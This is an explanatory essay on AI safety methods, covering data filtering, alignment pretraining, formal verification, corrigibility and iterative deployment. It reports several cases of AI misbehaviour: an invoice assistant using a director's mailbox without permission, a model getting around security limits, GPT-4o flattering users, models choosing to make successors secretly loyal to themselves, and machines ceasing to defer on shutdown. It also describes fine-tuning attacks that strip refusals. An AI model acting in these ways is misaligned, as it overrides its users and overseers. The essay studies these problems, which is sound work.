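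These results show that late repairs can take little time and few resources when a good test for the fault already exists. Without a test, the agents would have had no target, and nobody would have written one for emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it by accident. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That is probably the most useful experiment to run next, because harmless fine-tuning can easily weaken refusals.

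### The same measures without a host

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its old letters to patients so that it can draft new ones. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the old letters, mix in safety examples, test the result and decline to run it if it fails. None of these checks is reliable alone. In 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues produced a set of damaging training data that no screening tool flagged. They also built a model that gave answers with the worst harm rating to only 4.2% of instructions in an ordinary safety check, but to 63.3% under conditions the check didn't cover.

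Even if fine-tuning has weakened a hosted model's refusals, the developer's classifiers still check every request the clinic's staff send and every answer they get. When somebody discovers a new attack, the developer can retrain the classifiers for all its customers at once, or withdraw the model while working on a fix. Late safety work on a hosted model can therefore be very useful for limiting misuse, as long as the developer keeps doing it.

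If the clinic downloads an open-weight model instead, it has to do all of this itself. A careful clinic could use a fine-tuning method that preserves the model's refusals, stop training early, test the result and install a filter. The developer's late safety training still helps, because the model will probably give a safe answer when staff ask a careless question.

Someone who wants the model for a weapons project will leave out the classifiers and probes, which work only if the person running the model connects them. Qi and colleagues also point out that whoever runs an open model controls how it generates answers, so a refusal that depends on the first few words offers little protection. Training the refusal to extend beyond those words might make him work harder, but he can keep trying for as long as he likes.

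## What is gained by building safety in from the start?

The main reason to work on safety during pretraining is that an attacker who removes a model's refusals and filters still can't simply extract knowledge the model never acquired. Most experiments with pretraining safety change the training data. A few researchers would go further and build AI that is "safe by design", with a structure meant to rule out certain harms.

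### Leaving knowledge out

Omar's plan to remove virology papers closely resembles a real experiment. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons.

One version of the filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared over 90% of the documents with little computation. A small classifier then read the rest, because many texts that mention pathogens are ordinary biology. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was between 8% and 10% of the total.

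The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. The researchers first had to fix the biology test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods in the comparison. One of those methods, "circuit breaking", scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same text didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

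The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs wouldn't stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training text would be the harder part. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000 and covered only fairly harmless subjects related to the truly dangerous ones.

A filtered model can also use information it is given, and the filtered models did well on the biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. If the model stays on the developer's servers, its ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. The developer could let a vetted vaccine laboratory connect the model to a database of the removed papers, which would answer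 part of Ruth's objection that filtering harms medicine.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to reduce that harm by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of about 30. Token filtering did weaken the model's knowledge of biology a little. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, from 61 million parameters upwards, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

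Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also removed medical text, but alternated normal pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

Filtering offers much less protection against someone who has all the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested this with 3-billion-parameter models trained on protein sequences. Fine-tuning a filtered model on a mixture of viral and other data closed part of the gap in its predictions about viral proteins. When the researchers first trained the model on all the withheld data, no measurable gap remained. A developer therefore gains most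 by filtering out material that is hard to find or assemble.

Companies filter their training data, but outsiders can't tell how well. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. OpenAI reported filtering the data for its 2025 open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biology. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that few academic or non-profit groups can afford such research. She said the companies can afford it but reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright.

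### Teaching with harmful text

Removing harmful text works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. Models trained on more of these posts were better at recognising toxic language.

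Models trained on some toxic text also produced more of it, but Li and colleagues could steer a model away from toxic language by adjusting its internal signals while it was writing. This worked better on the models trained on some toxic text, up to a point, and did less damage to their other abilities. The researchers think a model that has seen little toxic language doesn't represent it separately from other concepts, so steering away from it disturbs those too.

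A developer can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had another model do the rewriting. A classifier scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. Pages with middling scores became explanations that kept the facts and added context. For example, a bare web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst pages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and essays on the ethics of the subject.

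Finally, the researchers scattered a warning tag through harmful text that remained in the training data. This enabled SafeBeam, a cautious method of generating answers. It keeps several possible continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and all received conventional safety training after pretraining. They all then refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics.

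| What the model read in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags, using SafeBeam | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues think this is because its training text included no harmful material, so it hadn't learned how to respond to it. The final improvement, from 20.0% to 8.4%, depends partly on SafeBeam, which changes how the program generates answers. Someone running a downloaded copy could turn SafeBeam off, so 20.0% is a better guide to the effect of the changed training text alone. When the researchers introduced the tags only after pretraining, about 30% of requests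 succeeded, which suggests that the tags need to be introduced earlier.

These results seem to contradict the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Instructions for growing a virus depend on precise facts found in few documents, so a developer can remove most of them. Being abusive or going along with a bad request requires no rare facts, and a model can pick up those tendencies almost anywhere in its training data. They offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits most of the evidence.

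Rathi and Radford's work gives some support for building safety in from the start. They taught models to refuse medical questions and answer others, and the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. It could apparently tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which was all the task required. But filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would have trouble teaching them different rules for two subjects missing from their training data. When whole documents were filtered out instead of individual tokens, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

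### What models read about AI

Web text also contains a lot about AI, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers about how a model might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up expectations about its own behaviour from such text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the training text about AI.

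The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving well under pressure for one model and misbehaving for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two options. In one situation, the assistant must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own.

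The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding stories of good behaviour reduced it to 9%. Adding stories of misbehaviour raised it to 51%. The researchers had written the stories to match the test situations, so they also tested the models on situations without matching stories. In those, the good stories reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad stories made no difference.

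The benefit persisted after ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good stories made the bad choice in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Training on the good stories also lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and it didn't prevent emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

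The timing of the good stories made surprisingly little difference. Models trained on them throughout pretraining made the bad choice in 13.2% of cases after post-training. Models trained on them only in the final 1% of training before post-training, with a tenth as many invented documents, made it in 15.2%. If this holds for larger models, a developer could correct a model's expectations about AI without paying for a new pretraining run.

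Other researchers have found the opposite. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on a set of written values to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining followed the values better than models trained on them only in "midtraining", the last part of pretraining, when developers often use higher-quality data. Only the models that started early improved on dilemmas about AI risk. The two projects used different texts and tests, so they don't show that one start time is best for everything.

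It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the benefits of such texts persisted through reinforcement learning, and another in which they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason. Tice and colleagues used neither method, though both are now common at leading companies. Their test also gave the model a choice between a plainly good option and a plainly bad one, while an agent that can see a password rarely has such a clear choice.

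### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues tested timing most directly, using the rewritten text, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model's training included the safety material from the beginning. For two others, they used only safe text at first and introduced the safety material after 20% or 60% of the training. They trained a fourth only on safe text throughout. Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of training, so all three starts were much earlier than post-training.

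With ordinary sampling, where the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely, starting partway through pretraining gave the best results. Before any post-training, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting partway through was also best after conventional post-training. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model that started at 20% retained its safety best.

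The results were different with SafeBeam. The model trained with the warning tags from the beginning was the safest at all three stages. Its internal signals also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly, which may be why it predicted the tag more reliably. But when the researchers used a program to search for strings of characters that would make a model comply, SafeBeam worked best on the models whose tags started at 20% or 60%. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked.

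Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts first, so that safety training has something to build on, but they haven't tested this explanation. The start time also changed how much safety material each model read. Quantity alone can't explain the results, though, because more material didn't consistently make a model safer.

An early start didn't make the models less capable. The table gives their average over seven standard tests, along with two of the individual scores.

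| Safety material starts after | Average of seven tests | School mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 7.4% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 4.9% | 6.0% |

The averages differ by at most 1.6 percentage points. Most of the gap between the first model and the last comes from the trivia test, perhaps because rewritten pages keep facts that a safe-only dataset leaves out. The models that started earlier were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, they refused a few more of these requests, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

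This experiment may be weak evidence about frontier models. A model that scores 7.4% on school mathematics can't plan a break-in, so the experiment measures only whether it continues or answers harmful requests, which is part of what developers of agents worry about. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are over a hundred times larger than the one tested. Filtering became more effective in larger models, but larger models were also more prone to emergent misalignment, so size can change results in either direction. The error ranges come from repeatedly sampling the finished models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the pretraining were repeated.

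The experiment is good evidence that timing can matter and that the earliest start isn't always best, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. A company could repeat it on progressively larger models before choosing a start time for its largest. This would be much cheaper than testing start times on the largest model itself.

### Proof before action

Changing a model's training data makes some harms less likely but doesn't rule them out. Several researchers have proposed designs intended to give stronger assurance. The invoice assistant that opened the director's mailbox and sent legal threats in her name is a useful test case for these designs.

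*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Bengio and Russell, describes one family of designs. These systems have three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof, which others can check, that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead show that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

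For the invoice assistant, the specification could require the director's approval before any message leaves her account. The world model would describe the email software, and the assistant could run only programs that came with a proof that they met the specification. A user could not bypass this with clever wording, because the verifier checks what the program does.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. Nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Supporters of guaranteed safety answer that a world model needs to cover only what matters for the task, and that the proof can still hold if the model leaves wide margins for what nobody knows. This is a good answer for email permissions or an electricity grid, where engineers can describe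 the relevant behaviour, but it is much less convincing for a general assistant, because its developer would have to specify in advance what counts as harm in every conversation.

Engineers have built parts of this, mainly for narrow systems. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. In 2017, a program called Reluplex proved properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but the networks had only 300 processing units each. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the wider plan through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. No developer has published such a proof for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

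### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio's own proposal is to build AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without having goals for changing it. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data. Another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true, without settling on one theory too soon. A chatbot learns to continue what people write, but this system would treat a person's statement as something to explain. If a man on the internet says a drug is harmless, the system would consider whether he says so because it is true or because he sells the drug.

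The design is meant to guarantee that the system has no goals of its own that could lead it to deceive people or resist being switched off. With enough computing power, training should bring the system's answers close to the correct probabilities, so that it could not choose answers for their effects. This would be true only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and a real system would have to stop well short of that.

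Someone can still turn a system that answers questions well into an agent. A short program could ask it which action is most likely to get every invoice paid by Friday, carry out the answer, and ask again. Companies also want agents because agents can carry out tasks themselves. Bengio and colleagues respond that the Scientist AI could supervise other companies' agents. Before the invoice assistant opened the mailbox, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high. This use is promising, but people would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much, and the Scientist AI could not block agents that nobody had connected to it.

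In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors, to develop the idea. The work remains a research programme, while the leading companies continue to train their best models to act as agents.

### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun would keep the agent but change how it chooses what to do. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a system's world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions. A "cost" module scores those results, with lower scores for better ones, and the system searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost comes from the task, and another part is built in so that users can't change it. LeCun calls such systems "objective-driven" and describes the built-in safety costs as guardrails. A kitchen robot, for instance, would have a guardrail against waving its arms while holding a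 knife near people.

A language model writes one token after another, and its safety depends on behavior it learned in training. LeCun's system would apply its guardrails each time it planned, so a user couldn't persuade it to ignore them. If the invoice assistant's objective heavily penalized using an account without permission, the assistant would choose a plan that didn't involve the director's mailbox over any plan that did.

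This works only if the world model predicts the harm and the cost module recognises it. The assistant might frighten customers in a way nobody had thought to penalise, just as a cleaning robot might switch off its camera. Steven Byrnes argued in a 2023 essay on LeCun's paper that nobody knows how to write built-in costs that would make a very capable system care about people. LeCun compares guardrails to the laws people write to govern one another, and expects engineers to improve them through experience. That is reasonable while mistakes are small, but it doesn't address Byrnes's worry about a system capable enough to exploit the first serious gap in its guardrails.

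The planning half of the design now works in simple settings. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters that learned from over a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. The experiments tested whether the arm reached a goal shown in a picture, but didn't test the kind of guardrails LeCun thinks would make such a system safe.

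### A machine that has to ask

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes an alternative to giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Chatbot developers usually treat the reward model's scores as the goal. Russell's machine would remain uncertain while people were using it, which is meant to give it a reason to ask questions and let people switch it off.

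*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) gives the mathematics. Suppose the invoice assistant is considering sending a legal threat, and *U* is how much the director would value its being sent. Sending the threat has an expected value of E[*U*], and doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can also ask the director, who will approve the threat if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative. Asking is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of either alternative.

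For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that sending the threat is worth 10 to the director and a 20% chance that it is worth −30, because it would offend a good customer. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8, because the director will stop the threat in the bad case. So the assistant has a reason to ask even though sending the threat looks worthwhile.

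The guarantee depends on the director answering correctly. Suppose she is in a hurry and gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Asking is now worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 30, or 4.5, which is still better than 2. But if the assistant becomes 98% sure that she wants the threat sent, sending it without asking is worth 9.2 and asking is worth only 7.2. The assistant will then stop asking, and if it is wrong, she loses her chance to correct it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) develops this objection and shows that a machine with a faulty model of human preferences may have no reason to obey an instruction to shut down.

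Russell answers that a machine should start with a wide enough range of possible preferences that it never rules out the true ones, and that a machine that had correctly learned what people want would rarely need to be stopped. The first point is sound advice but hard to follow, since designers can't list every preference people might have. The second doesn't help someone who can't tell whether a machine has learned those preferences correctly or is confident but wrong.

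Researchers have built such machines for small problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. It infers the right design, out of more than 10^400 possibilities, from what the player does, and it reduced the number of actions players needed. But a misplaced block is easy to remove, and the player usually knows what house she wants. Neither is true of many of the decisions companies now hand to agents.

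## What can be learned only after release?

OpenAI thinks developers have to learn about safety by releasing systems in steps and using what they learn from each to make the next one safer. The company calls this "iterative deployment". It is similar to how Russell's machine would learn what people want by watching what they do.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons for releasing AI systems gradually. One is that a laboratory can't foresee everything. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, and still expected people to find good and bad uses that nobody had predicted. The other is that society needs time to adjust. For example, teachers who have seen a chatbot write clumsy essays can change their exams before a better chatbot arrives.

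Some early evidence supports the first reason. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, its safeguards mainly targeted dangers that researchers had predicted, such as political disinformation. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), staff later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing the model, often for other purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of answers, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles. A trial with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and staff came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. OpenAI didn't publish counts for each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how far the predictions were off.

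### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI first released a model in steps in 2019, with GPT-2. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense, and the company worried that people would use it maliciously. So in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May, August and November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

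*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2's staged release, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August of that year, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might affect whether it released the largest one.

By November, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next size, but only to 6.91 for the largest, with 1.5 billion. This small last increase made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had built a program that detected about 95% of the largest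 model's text, but thought the program too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

Most of this didn't depend on public release, since the partners could have done their surveys and experiments with private copies. Only the finding of no visible misuse came from releasing the model to the public, and OpenAI admitted it couldn't know about every threat. The delay also gave society limited protection, because several other researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part that year.

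### What OpenAI made of it

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to a view it no longer holds. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at all mental tasks), to arrive in a sudden jump. Developers who expect such a jump can practise for it only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

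Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 decisions and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He said that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment and was not based on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof onto people who urged caution, and would "just keep shipping" unless they had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

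Brundage seems to be right about the method, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, under a plan it could change in response to new findings. This fits the company's own description of iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to that strategy. The worry may look misplaced only because the model turned out to do little harm, which nobody could be sure of in February 2019.

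Altman also says that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the company has put more emphasis on safety work before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI still expects to learn from public use, but it now begins monitoring models well before release.

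### What 100,000 clean tests leave open

Tests can miss failures that appear in public use because the public has far more conversations with a chatbot than a developer runs tests. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00003, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation with the chatbot every week, a failure rate at that bound would produce 1.2 billion × 0.00003, or about 36,000, dangerous answers a week.

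This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations people will have, that the results are independent, that testers recognise every failure, and that the chatbot behaves the same way in use as in the tests. These assumptions can easily fail after release, because attackers search for failures on purpose and ordinary users keep finding new things to ask. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits designed to expose bad behaviour.

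To lower the ceiling to one failure a week, the developer would need about 3.6 billion tests without a failure, as many conversations as the public has in three weeks. Gradual release is a compromise. If the true rate were 3 in 100,000 and only 1% of users got the chatbot at first, they would have about 360 bad conversations in the first week, compared with 36,000 in a full release. That is enough for a developer to notice if it knows what to look for, but some of those 360 people might be seriously harmed.

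### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and was not looking for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

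The automated tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on testing, and the launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI chose to trust the good results over a few testers' unease and launched the update.

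The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

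OpenAI then promised to:

- add flattery tests to its launch checks
- let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when user trials look good
- give hands-on testers' impressions more weight
- let volunteers try some updates before launch
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI took this as evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss. Real use did reveal this problem, but the company could have found it earlier. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and a test for flattery didn't require a public launch. The trial with real users was misleading because it mainly measured what people liked, and people often like being flattered. Real use therefore reveals harm only if someone measures the harm. The rollback was quick, but it couldn't undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

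In a later case, internal use was enough to reveal problems that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which some staff could use under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions, including getting around security limits. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

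The company presents this as a success for iterative deployment. It is good evidence that developers can learn from use what they missed in testing, but it weakens the case for learning from the public, since a limited group of insiders was enough. Public release is harder to replace when the danger depends on the number and variety of users. A few hundred employees are unlikely to encounter a one-in-a-million failure, think of every fraud that strangers will try, or include enough people with severe depression to show how months of a model agreeing with them can affect them.

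### Who is watching, and who must be told

Monitoring after release is partly automatic. OpenAI uses moderation models to sort text and has used GPT-4 to help make moderation decisions, so that human moderators see less abusive material. Staff can review what customers plan to build, limit how fast an account can send requests, and investigate incidents. User ratings and complaints provide more evidence, although the GPT-4o update showed that harmful behavior can still get high ratings.

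The developer sees nearly all of this data and decides how much of it to publish. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists investigations of covert influence campaigns, plans for regular community safety reports, and a framework for disclosing misalignment, published with six initial reports. These give outsiders useful cases to study, but outsiders would need the underlying records to tell how common the problems are.

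Embedded evaluators could help check the company's account. In September 2026 Altman promised them "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI named four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. These limits matter in cases like GPT-4o, where the best warning was some testers' feeling that something was off. An outsider would be more likely to learn of such a feeling by talking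 to staff than by reading test results.

The law also requires developers to report some incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

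California's rule mainly covers catastrophic risk and loss of control, so the GPT-4o update almost certainly would not have fallen under it. The European rule might cover the man whose nightly conversations with a chatbot put him in hospital. But someone would first have to connect his illness to the chatbot, and it may be that neither his doctors nor the developer saw both the illness and the conversations.

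### Harm that can't be taken back

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, agrees with OpenAI that some dangers may appear only in real use. But he concludes that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build and require safety guarantees before development begins. He recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users and that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Developers could correct those systems, but Janků fears that releasing a more advanced system too early could have irreversible consequences.

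OpenAI answers that it wouldn't release every system in the same way. It has said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted. Its 2025 account suggests giving a dangerous model only to trusted users, or releasing something the model has made instead of the model itself. A company could publish a new drug, for instance, and keep the AI that designed it private. This is sensible, but it works only if the company recognises the danger before release, and the main argument for iterative deployment is that laboratories often can't do so.

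If each system differs only slightly from the one before, most lessons carry over and a new failure will probably resemble an old one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's future systems would fit that pattern. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

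With open weights, a developer may learn something alarming too late to act on it. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Hosting a model first is still better than publishing the weights at once, because the developer can study real use for a while. Releasing smaller models first can also help. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and could have withheld the next version if an earlier one had caused harm. Once the weights are out, a developer mostly has to rely on outside reports.

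Learning from release also raises the question of consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry would be allowed to do. OpenAI argued in 2023 that first-hand experience had drawn more people into the debate about AI. That may be true, but people who learn about an experiment by being in it haven't agreed to take part. Release can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, such as those who receive phishing emails written with one.

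Inviting volunteers to try an update first would partly answer this objection. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) goes further and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out. The board would take some decisions away from the company that profits from the release, though it couldn't obtain the consent of everyone a model might affect.

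### Trials before sale, surveillance after

Chaudhry's comparison with other industries is only partly right, because drug companies also learn from the public. They must first test a new medicine on consenting volunteers, usually in small groups and then larger ones, and a regulator decides whether the results justify selling it. After approval, they must keep collecting reports of side effects and passing them to the regulator.

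Medicine needs both steps for the same reason as in the chatbot calculation. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug and none has liver failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million patients would include about 1,000 cases. Some harms also take time to emerge. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, because a long trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

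An opinion article in Observer, written after Amodei's call for a slowdown, uses the example of medicines to argue for controlling release instead of research. Laboratories could keep developing new models, but regulators or independent evaluators would test each one before it became widely available. This would not satisfy Janků, who thinks some systems are too dangerous to build, and it does not address theft or harm during internal use.

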